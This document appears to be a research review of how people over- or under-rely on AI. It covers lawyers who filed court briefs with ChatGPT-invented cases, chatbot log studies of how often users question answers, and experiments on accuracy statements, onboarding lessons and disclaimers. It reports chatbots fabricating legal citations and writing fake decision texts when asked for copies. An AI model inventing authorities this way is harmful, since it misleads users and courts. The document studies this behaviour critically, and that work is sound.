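*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline, was the first prominent case of a lawyer citing decisions that AI had invented. The plaintiff's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal precedents, but his firm had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. He testified that he had falsely assumed it was "like a super search engine", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

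Schwartz's mistake follows from thinking of the tool as a search engine. A search engine may return an irrelevant document, but it doesn't normally return one that never existed. The idea was common, since "search engine" was among the most frequent metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected. But Schwartz's description of his belief doesn't show that an advertisement caused it.

According to Judge Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz looked for the full text of one invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and relied on it even though he could not find it. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified, and he supposed that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. (The order leaves open whether he searched before the first filing or only before he sent the court copies of the decisions.) His search correctly turned up nothing, but he found an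 innocent explanation for this because he didn't think the case could be made up.

Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that when the court demanded copies of the cases, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A lawyer who read it closely would have had good reason to suspect it without searching any database.

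Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases, but this failure had little to do with AI. He trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that both men had acted in bad faith. He also rejected Schwartz's testimony that he had misunderstood a standard abbreviation for a series of law reports. A lawyer who faces punishment has a strong reason to present himself as honestly mistaken, so such statements are weak evidence of what he believed at the time.

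### Belief, haste and failure to check

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025) collected lawyers' explanations from court records. The table separates what some of them said they believed from the pressure they were under and the checks they made.

| Lawyer | Belief about the tool | Haste or disruption | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Did not know that AI often invents sources | – | Did not compare quotations with reliable sources |
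| South Carolina | "Naïve understanding of the technology" | Was in a hurry | None |
| Louisiana | Did not realise that a Westlaw product used AI that could invent cases | – | Used that product to verify the citations |
| Washington, DC | Had never had a problem with an AI tool from Lexis, another legal publisher | – | Did not double-check, despite a warning from Lexis |
| Indiana | – | Had three days to file | Did not carefully review a paralegal's draft |
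| Texas | Did not know that a clerk had used AI | Assistant absent, computer trouble | Read the draft but did not thoroughly examine the cases |

All six necessarily involved inadequate checking, because a thorough check would have caught the errors. Two possible reasons are trust in the tool and lack of time. A lawyer who thinks the tool can't invent cases may skip the check even when there is time for it, while a lawyer with only three days might skip it no matter who wrote the draft.

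According to 404 Media, lawyers most often blamed their assistants. If a lawyer didn't know that an assistant had used AI, claims about AI can't have influenced his decision to sign the filing, although they may have influenced the assistant.

The Louisiana and Washington cases come closest to showing the effect of a seller's reputation. Both lawyers used products from established legal publishers, and the Washington lawyer had used Westlaw for twenty years before switching to Lexis. But he attributed his confidence to the tool's good record. A user who misses a tool's errors can also believe it has a good record, so an inflated expectation can survive.

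In 2026, similar failures occurred among people who had better reasons to be careful. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes a Nevada case in which lawyers filed a brief to correct their invented citations and included more of them. By then they knew that their citations could be false, so a belief that AI never invents cases can't explain the second brief. In Delaware, a local lawyer said that he had received a flawed filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. His account suggests that haste played a part.

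In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist. The citation apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### What the count of court cases measures

The best-known record of AI hallucinations in legal filings is the database of Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports that it held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. On 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

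Charlotin's database mainly includes cases in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. An entry may record only a warning. In Vaquill's count from October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Some of the people without a lawyer may have had no better source of help, so it could have been sensible for them to use AI, though not to leave its output unchecked.

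Totals for the same courts vary widely with the definition used. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases with AI problems in published judgments from England and Wales in 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 by October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases and isn't limited to one year.

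Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases. His total grew by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 cases from that period, so he seems to have added many older ones. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as he adds more.

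Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence of whether lawyers have become more careful. For example, a lawyer who accepts every citation will file 80% fewer false ones if she switches from a model that invents 10 in 100 to one that invents 2 in 100. Her overreliance is still 100%, because she accepts every invented citation.

The growth before 2026 is just as hard to interpret. News of *Mata* spread a strongly negative view of what chatbots can do, and Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that it would stop other professionals from making the same mistake. Yet American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, by Vaquill's count. The warning may still have had some effect. If lawyers used AI in 30 times as many filings in 2025, the rate of exposed errors per filing halved, but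 nobody has counted those filings. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have learned to look for invented cases, which would raise the count even if lawyers made no more mistakes.

Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

### How often chatbot users question an answer

Chat logs solve part of this problem because they include ordinary conversations as well as disasters. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to the release of their ChatGPT conversations.

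A language model sorted each user's message into one of four groups:

- *Checking* means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?"
- *Challenging* means disputing the answer or offering a correction, whether or not the user is right.
- *Accepting* means carrying on without visibly doing either.
- *Not qualifying* covers cases in which the answer made no checkable claim or the user didn't respond to it.

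Users checked or challenged 28.7% of qualifying answers, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying answers, users checked or challenged about 71% or more. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%), perhaps because users soon find out when code doesn't work.

The table shows which features of an answer were associated with more questioning. A figure of 1.83 means the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.83 times as high when the feature was present, after adjustment for factors such as topic and length.

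| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address (less detailed adjustment) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

These features may not have caused the questioning. For example, a chatbot may add a disclaimer when the topic is risky, and users may be more careful about risky topics anyway. The features were also weak predictors of what users would do. They scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59.

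Users often had little they could check. About 32% of the qualifying answers appeared to mention research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The phrase detector used to find these mentions was right in about two-thirds of a small sample, which would lower the 32% to about 21%. The exported logs may also be missing some links that users saw.

### Why silence is not acceptance

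The "accepting" label is based on what a user typed, so it doesn't show whether she believed the answer. A user who checked the answer elsewhere before asking her next question gets the same label as one who believed it at once. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that drew no reply, and a user who thinks an answer is nonsense may close the window without replying. The label is imperfect even as a description of the text, since a human reviewer agreed with it in only 81% of the sampled cases.

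Suppose 100 users each get a wrong answer:

| What the user does | Users | Label in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes it and carries on | 25 | Accepting |
| Finds the error elsewhere and carries on | 15 | Accepting |
| Disputes it | 20 | Challenging |
| Asks "Are you sure?" | 10 | Checking |
| Disbelieves it and leaves | 30 | None |

In the log, 40 of the 70 users who replied, or 57%, seem to have accepted the error, although only 25 of the 100 users simply believed it. The log can also understate acceptance. If the chatbot reassures 8 of the 10 users who asked whether it was sure, those 8 also end up with a false belief but appear in the log as sceptics. Schwartz and LoDuca had the same problem when they gave the court copies of cases from the system that had invented them.

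Neither collection was built to record what users had heard about a chatbot before they used it. To find out whether an advertisement made people question fewer answers, researchers would have to link each user's conversations to the advertising that user saw, and preferably choose at random who saw it.

### Correct answers that nobody used

Underreliance almost never reaches a court or a regulator. Suppose a chatbot gives a lawyer 100 precedents, of which 95 are real and useful and 5 are invented. If she cites them all, a judge may fine her, and Charlotin may add her to his database. If she ignores the whole list because she has read about *Mata*, her client loses the 95 real precedents, but no judge will record that loss in an order.

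The FTC's cases have the same bias, because they concern sellers who promise too much. Dismissive claims about AI, such as the publishers' policies that Lin criticises, do not advertise a product, so they do not appear in these cases.

Biswas and Lin's data probably include some underreliance. Their "challenging" label covers users who tried to correct an answer that was already right, and researchers could find these users by grading a random sample of the disputed answers for accuracy. If they also graded a sample of the "accepted" answers, they could see whether users disputed wrong answers more often than right ones. Neither sample would include people who distrust chatbots too much to use one.

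## Onboarding, demonstrations and exposure to errors before use

Designers use the term *onboarding* for teaching people what an AI is good and bad at before they use it. This might help both a lawyer who cites a case a chatbot invented and one who ignores 95 real ones. Researchers have told people how accurate an AI is, shown them its mistakes, taught them which tasks it handles badly and corrected their opinion of their own skill. A remedy for overreliance works if people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

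A higher final score doesn't prove that a remedy works in this sense. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) shows that people can score better just by accepting more of an AI's advice, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Two remedies can raise scores equally while one increases reliance and the other reduces it. In the invented example below, an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right.

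| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preparation | 70% | 70% | 62 |
| A message that makes people accept more | 80% | 80% | 68 |
| A lesson that helps people spot errors | 70% | 40% | 68 |

In their review, Raees and Papangelis count 7 experiments in which remedies improved appropriate reliance, 5 in which they reduced it and 6 with no clear effect. The remedies they list as helpful, such as cognitive forcing and second opinions, are mostly applied while people are using the AI.

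### Stating the AI's accuracy

The simplest way to prepare users is to tell them how accurate the model is. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 Americans to predict whether people at 40 speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others saw no figure. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

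The accuracy figures were all true. The researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on a separate set of 500 people but made identical predictions for the 40 events. A buyer of real software is in much the same position, because the seller's test data may differ considerably from the buyer's own.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports how often people agreed with a model before they received feedback. They agreed on about 75% of final decisions when they saw no accuracy figure, and a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference. Agreement rose to about 80% when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, so a 35-point increase in the claim, from 60% to 95%, raised agreement by about 5 points.

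A later experiment, reported in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), also found small effects. Stated accuracy accounted for about 0.7% of the variation in how often people agreed with a model and 3.5% of the variation in the trust they reported. Measuring only reported trust would therefore have overstated the effect on people's decisions.

People can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which predictions are wrong. If the 5-point rise in the speed-dating experiment applied equally to right and wrong predictions, people shown 20 predictions would accept 0.8 more of the 16 right ones and 0.2 more of the 4 wrong ones. They would score slightly better, with less underreliance but more overreliance. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reported that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether, or for whom, information about a model helps people use its recommendations appropriately.

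Yin and colleagues found that a model's stated accuracy mattered less once people had seen its actual score. The earlier claim still had a significant effect in a version of the experiment where that score was 100%, but almost none where it was 55%. This is reassuring about exaggerated advertising, but the researchers gave participants an exact score, while chatbot users have to notice errors themselves.

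### French trains and weather forecasts

People might ignore accuracy figures because percentages mean little to them. To test this, He and colleagues had 281 people decide ten loan applications with advice from a system whose stated accuracy was 75%. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw the accuracy figure, and a third saw both and an analogy. The analogies compared the system's accuracy to the punctuality of French trains, the efficacy of a vaccine or the reliability of a weather forecast.

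Neither the figure nor the analogies had a significant effect on reliance. However, the analogies made decisions somewhat less accurate. People who saw one decided 48% of applications correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the figure and 54% for those who saw neither. A second experiment, in which each of 248 people saw analogies from several domains, also found no improvement in reliance.

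An analogy can give people a feel for a percentage, but participants' comments suggest that its effect also depends on their experience and opinion of trains or weather forecasts. Several had never taken a French train. Another distrusted week-long forecasts and so distrusted the system too.

He and colleagues suspect that people relied on the system too little because they overestimated their own ability to judge loans. Their figures also show considerable overreliance. Participants scored 52%, and about half their mistakes came from rejecting right advice and half from accepting wrong advice. The system was right on seven applications and wrong on three, so they rejected about 34% of its right advice and accepted about 81% of its wrong advice. Accepting the same share of advice at random would have given them about 58%.

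Those participants needed help telling the system's correct advice from its incorrect advice, and no statement about average accuracy could provide it. A general inclination to trust automation didn't help either. People who were more inclined to trust automation switched to the system's correct advice more often, but they also gave up their own correct decisions more often.

### Preparing users for a flawed assistant

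A company may have a different aim, which is to stop customers from giving up on an imperfect product. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. They deliberately set its accuracy at 50%, because people in a pilot test expected about 75%. They prepared users in three ways:

- a gauge showing that the assistant was right 50% of the time
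- examples of sentences with the assistant's decision on each, including a likely mistake
- a slider for choosing between more detections and fewer false alarms.

In the first study, people who didn't see the gauge expected the assistant to be right about 79% of the time. Those who saw it expected about 68%, which was still considerably higher than the true figure they had just read.

In the second study, participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Each version made ten errors, but one raised 8 false alarms and missed 2 requests, while the other raised 2 false alarms and missed 8 requests. Among people using the version that missed more requests, any one of the three preparations raised acceptance from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7. With the other version, preparation made no significant difference to acceptance.

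This study measured satisfaction and acceptance, meaning whether people would use the assistant, recommend it and find it helpful, but not overreliance or underreliance. Preparation made no significant difference to how accurately people handled their emails. The study therefore shows that a modest introduction can make users happier with a poor assistant, consistent with the contrast effect Khadpe and colleagues found, but it does not show that such an introduction makes users more careful.

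Users also misjudged the accuracy of the two versions, estimating about 71% for the one that raised false alarms and about 58% for the one that missed requests. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easy to ignore, while a missed request means scheduling a meeting by hand. The error counts also imply that the workloads differed, with 7 real requests for one group and 13 for the other. Either way, people seem to have judged accuracy partly by how much trouble the errors caused them. People who learn about a chatbot from its mistakes may do the same, and remember one disruptive mistake better than several they never had to fix.

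### When people see the AI fail

Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than humans do, according to a summary by Yin and colleagues. People also lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake, according to He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) in *Knowing About Knowing*. This reaction, called *algorithm aversion*, leads to underreliance when people give up a tool that would have outperformed them. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they could make small adjustments to its forecasts.

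Mistakes don't always have this effect. Yin and colleagues describe a simulated factory in which people worked with an automated quality monitor. Their trust settled at a level that roughly matched the monitor's accuracy, though failures affected trust more than successes did.

In the speed-dating experiments, people who learned both their own score and the model's tended to trust the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it did much worse than its stated accuracy. This exploratory analysis suggests that exposure to errors might backfire when people see the AI's mistakes but not their own, or when they have first heard an inflated claim, which makes an AI that still outperforms them look like a failure.

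*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether training with a more active kind of exposure would teach people when to trust an AI. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review they decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and the highlighted words that had influenced it, and decided again. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after, and the AI was right on eight in each set.

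In between, three groups "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the advice was right, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The table shows the results for the debugging groups, including one that saw the AI's worst performances first.

| | All debugging groups, before | All debugging groups, after | Worst-first group, before | Worst-first group, after |
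| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final decisions correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Kept own wrong answer when the AI was right | 62% | 70% | 57% | 71% |
| Gave up own right answer when the AI was wrong | 36% | 39% | 41% | 39% |

In a study by He and colleagues, debugging did not help people tell when to rely on the AI. Contrary to the researchers' aim, underreliance rose and overreliance hardly changed. They suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people reluctant to rely on it.

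The evidence for actual harm is weaker. Changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the control group, so debugging may not have caused the decline. People took 51 minutes on average to finish the study, which the researchers had expected to take 30, and some were probably tired by the second set of reviews.

Debugging also didn't lower people's opinion of the AI much. They thought it was right on about 6 reviews in 10 both before and after debugging, when the true figure was 8. The training may have missed a chance to correct this underestimate, because the AI was wrong on half of the debugging examples, compared with a fifth of the reviews in the main task. Showing many errors is a sensible way to teach people what errors look like, but it gives a false idea of how common they are unless the trainer also states the real rate.

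The experiment also tested whether errors seen early affect reliance more than errors seen late. He and colleagues expected the order of the examples to affect how appropriately people relied on the AI, because earlier research had found that first impressions strongly affect trust. The order made no significant difference. In the group that saw successes first, 14 people scored at least 80% on the second set without accepting all the advice, compared with 9 in each of the other debugging groups and 11 in the control group. He and colleagues call this partial support for an effect of order, but differences this small could easily arise by chance among groups of about 60.

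### Teaching people where the AI fails

Debugging left people to work out for themselves what the AI's errors had in common, which is hard. In an earlier study by Mozannar and others, only half of the participants correctly described when an AI did badly after looking at examples. Those who did went on to make better decisions. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method that writes the descriptions automatically.

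Their main task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. The method has four steps.

1. People do the task without the AI and then with it. This shows where they make mistakes and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
2. Software represents each photograph as a point, with similar photographs close together. It then searches for regions in which people would make fewer mistakes if they always used the AI's answer, or always ignored it.
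3. A language model describes each region in words.
4. New users practise on an example from each region and learn the rule that goes with it.

The search in the second step looks for the largest gain, defined for a region N as

gain(N) = Σ (loss under people's present habit − loss under the new rule),

where the sum runs over the photographs in the region. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the gain is the number of mistakes that the rule would prevent. For instance, if people make 30 mistakes on a set of night-time photographs and the AI makes 12, the rule "use the AI here" has a gain of 18. The software also requires that a region be neither very small nor very large, and that the same rule suit most of the photographs in it.

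In the third step, the language model receives 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description. The software then finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the model revises the description to exclude the first and include the second. In one case, the first description mentioned highways at night in various kinds of weather. After the software found a busy city street at night that also seemed to fit, the model added that the highways were uncongested.

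Each lesson begins with the user judging a photograph while seeing the AI's answer. She learns whether she and the AI were each right, then reads a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the AI there, and how well people and the AI each perform. She can look through more photographs from the region. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

A second task used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and short explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Everyone in both experiments, including people who had no lessons, first saw a card stating the AI's average accuracy. Any benefit of the lessons is therefore in addition to the benefit of stating accuracy.

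| | Traffic lights, correct | Pressed "Use AI" on traffic lights | Exam questions, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a significant difference after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). With about 50 people in each group, the true gain could be roughly 2 to 9 points. People also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

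Mozannar and colleagues focus on accuracy and use of the AI, so their main results don't separate overreliance from underreliance. Still, the higher score is better evidence than usual that people could tell when to rely on the AI. People and the AI were about equally accurate, so someone who swapped more of her own answers for the AI's at random would still have scored about 79%. To reach 82.6%, people must have chosen better when to use the AI, or become better at spotting traffic lights through practice. People who took a simpler course scored 80.4%. That course included practice and feedback on regions found by another method, but no descriptions. The difference between the two courses could be due to chance, so it's unclear from this experiment how much the descriptions added.

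The lessons made no difference on exam questions. People using GPT-3.5 without the lessons already scored slightly higher than the model did by itself, and more than 20 points higher than they did alone. Mozannar and colleagues think GPT-3.5's explanations had already given users much of what they needed, because they often stated that the model could not answer. Lessons about an AI's weak spots may therefore add little when its answers already show users where it is unsure.

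A lesson also has to describe something the user can recognise. According to the card for traffic lights, the AI was right on 62% of photographs with one to four lights and 86% of those with none. A user trying to find out whether a photograph contains a light can't apply that directly. A lesson about highways at night is easier to apply, because she can see at once whether a photograph shows one.

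The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, because it considers only two actions, using the AI's answer or ignoring it, and people often rewrite part of a chatbot's answer. Mozannar and colleagues leave cases where people and the AI work on an answer together for future research.

Shorter lessons may help too. In a study by Chiang and others, described by He and colleagues, a brief session on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data reduced overreliance on unfamiliar cases. A good remedy must also leave people accepting the model's right answers, which reduced overreliance alone does not show.

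### Learning about one's own skill

Whether someone should follow an AI's advice depends on their own ability as well as the AI's. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He and colleagues asked 249 people to answer multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less, and so benefited less from its advice. This kind of underreliance has little to do with what people have heard about AI.

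One study tested a tutorial meant to correct people's misjudgments of their own performance. After a wrong answer, participants saw the right one, with an explanation of why it was right and why theirs was wrong. The tutorial made their self-estimates much more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but people who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and scored significantly worse. Overall, the improvement in reliance and performance was not statistically significant.

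He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave the second group an illusion of being better than the AI. Accurate self-knowledge could have that effect. Suppose a woman gets 70% of such questions right but thinks she gets 50%. The AI gets 80% right, but she thinks it gets 58%, about what participants in the hotel-review study believed. Before the tutorial, she thinks the AI is better than she is, so she follows it and scores 80%. Afterwards, she knows that she gets 70% right, so she follows her own judgement and scores 70%. Her score falls because the tutorial corrected her underestimate of herself but not her underestimate of the AI.

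Luck can produce a similar pattern in any comparison of scores before and after such a tutorial. Many people who underestimate their performance on one set of questions happened to do unusually well on it, so as a group they tend to do worse on the next set, whatever they learn in between. People who overestimate themselves tend to improve for the same reason.

People should see their own accuracy alongside the AI's on the same questions. The feedback screen in the speed-dating experiments showed both. It couldn't show people which individual predictions to reject, but it could show them whether to rely on themselves or the AI when they had no other basis for deciding.

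### Demonstrations of success

Sellers more often introduce an AI by showing its successes than its errors. A demonstration can correct underreliance in someone who has never seen a current system work, but it is weak evidence of how often the AI makes mistakes. If a presenter picks ten tasks at random, an AI that fails on one task in ten has a 35% chance of completing them all without a mistake, and one that fails on one in four has a 6% chance. If the presenter picks tasks that the AI is known to handle well, a perfect performance is no evidence of its error rate on other tasks.

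Demonstrations may also affect behaviour more than belief, as they did in the AutonoDrive study, where people who had ridden along were slower to take back control.

Viewers of a demonstration need to know how far success on one task carries over to another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* discusses this in terms of "generalization functions", the ways people infer from some of a model's answers how it will do elsewhere. The paper proposes plain-language reports of a model's expected behaviour, because most people can't tell what a score of 85% on a benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions, means for their own work. This proposal has not been tested, and the loan experiment gives reason for caution, because people in it did no better with an explanation of accuracy than without one.

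### AI-literacy courses

AI literacy courses teach how the technology works, what it is good for and where it fails, and they are spreading quickly in education. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, point out that the evidence for training teachers this way comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. None of these shows whether people use AI better afterwards.

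Experiments on literacy training show a similar gap between knowing how a model learns and noticing what it is doing in a conversation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by playing the part of a model in training. They scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy questionnaire (55.2 against 51.4), with the largest gain in data literacy. But there was no statistically significant improvement in their self-rated ability to recognise persuasion by AI (5.53 against 5.42) or in their scores for detecting AI (5.16 against 4.89).

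Xiao and colleagues ran a course that taught 87 university teachers to recognise AI's strengths and limits, write prompts and evaluate outputs. For their main assignment, the teachers built and tested chatbots for their own work, which they could then release to students and colleagues. The researchers analysed 214 chatbots and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half, and found that the teachers' tests did not match how people later used the chatbots. A teacher who has learned to question a chatbot carefully can still fail to anticipate her students' questions, and so form a good impression of a system she has tried only on her own kind of request.

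Some evidence suggests that knowledge about chatbots helps. In the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, Yazan and colleagues found that people with higher chatbot literacy were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot had misled them. This is more encouraging than a fall in trust would be, because it concerns people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers measured people's existing literacy and didn't assign anyone to a course. People who know a lot about chatbots may also be better at searching the web or at quizzes, which could explain the result.

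Instruction can also leave people feeling more knowledgeable without improving their decisions. In the loan experiment, people who were very familiar with the subject of their analogy felt they understood the system better than people who weren't, yet the analogies lowered accuracy overall. Kocielnik and colleagues' examples of the email assistant's decisions raised people's ratings of how well they understood it from 5.44 to 5.90 out of 7, but in their second study the preparations did not improve accuracy on the task. Every video that Chen and colleagues showed, whatever its message, made people more confident in their ratings of what language models can do.

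A course could do harm if that confidence led people to check less. It could also put them off AI, as Tully and colleagues' findings suggest. Course designers could test for both effects by giving students a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers to judge before and after the course, and comparing the changes with those in a group that had not yet taken it. Without the right answers, a course that taught students to reject everything would look like a success.

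### When the model changes

A lesson about an AI's errors describes the version that the teacher tested. The lawyer in the earlier example had a chatbot that was right on 40% of requests for legal precedents. If a course teaches her never to use it for precedents, she avoids 60 wrong answers and gives up 40 right ones for every 100 requests. If an update then raises the chatbot's accuracy on precedents to 90%, following the same rule means giving up 90 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones.

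She won't discover this if she has stopped asking the chatbot. Even if she starts again, her old results will lower her estimate of its accuracy. Suppose she checked 100 precedents from the old version and found 40 right, and now checks 50 from the new one and finds 45 right. If she gives every answer equal weight, she will estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 57% (85 out of 150). She needs to know that the product has changed and that her old results don't apply to the new version.

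Lists of questions that chatbots get wrong go out of date in the same way. For example, stronger models often got Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions right. Mozannar and colleagues' exam questions came with answers from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so its weak subjects are a poor guide to a current system's.

Lessons about when to rely on an AI can also become outdated, which may be more dangerous. A company might replace a model that usually declines questions it can't answer correctly with one that usually guesses. Users who had rightly learned that the old model's answers were nearly always correct would keep accepting the new model's answers, even though far more of those answers would be wrong.

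Some kinds of preparation are easier to keep current than others. A company can replace an accuracy figure in minutes, though the figure helps little. Mozannar and colleagues' software can search for new regions whenever a model changes, but it needs fresh answers from the model, data on human performance and users willing to repeat the lessons. Lessons about a user's own accuracy still apply after an update, but she has to compare her accuracy with a new figure for the AI. Companies could make this easier by dating their guidance, naming the version it applies to and telling users which kinds of task the AI now does more or less reliably than the previous version did.

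## Warnings, uncertainty, sources and required checking during use

What people learn about an AI can go out of date when the model changes, but guidance shown with each answer can change with the model. A chatbot can display a warning, express uncertainty, explain its answer or link to sources, and its interface can make users stop and think. Some of these measures mainly make people more or less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, while others help them identify the wrong ones.

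### A warning on every answer

Many chatbots display a standing disclaimer, such as a line saying that the AI can make mistakes. The same line appears beside right and wrong answers, so users can't tell from it which answers to reject. It can help them only by prompting them to check or to think harder.

Users may pay little attention to a disclaimer. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5, and its position made no significant difference. But the average rating was 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for bold type, so these ratings are a poor measure of influence. In their comments, some participants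 took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and one said it made them more confident in the information. Liao and Sundar's experiment, in which a warning icon alone did not lower trust in false health answers, is better evidence.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a disclaimer changes decisions. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from the LSAT and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o, and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right. One group saw plain advice. For the other groups, the researchers did one of the following:

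- added a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information"
- highlighted the words that the model had been least sure of
- gave the reasoning but left out the answer, so that people had to work it out.

The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each question had five options, so "unhelpful advice" includes advice to swap one wrong answer for another.

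| Advice | Rejected helpful advice (underreliance) | Followed unhelpful advice (overreliance) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 34% | 56% | 90 |
| With disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 73 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 48% | 38% | 86 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 42% | 37% | 79 |

For someone who follows advice at random, as Ben did, the rates of overreliance and underreliance add up to 100%. With plain advice the total was 90%, so people chose only slightly better than at random. Highlighting cut overreliance by 18 points but raised underreliance by 14, so people mostly just followed less advice. The model had given the highlighted words a low probability, which can happen simply because another word would have done as well.

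On the logic questions, overreliance and underreliance both fell only with the disclaimer, and Bo and colleagues conclude that it improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04). The disclaimer may have made people reread the argument, but the result could also be due to chance. The researchers compared the same measure 12 times, across three kinds of advice, two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong in 12 comparisons. On the jars, counting only people who adopted the advice almost completely, the disclaimer lowered overreliance from 32% to 21%, while underreliance rose from 53% to 61%, though not significantly. The disclaimer did not significantly change the accuracy of final answers on either task.

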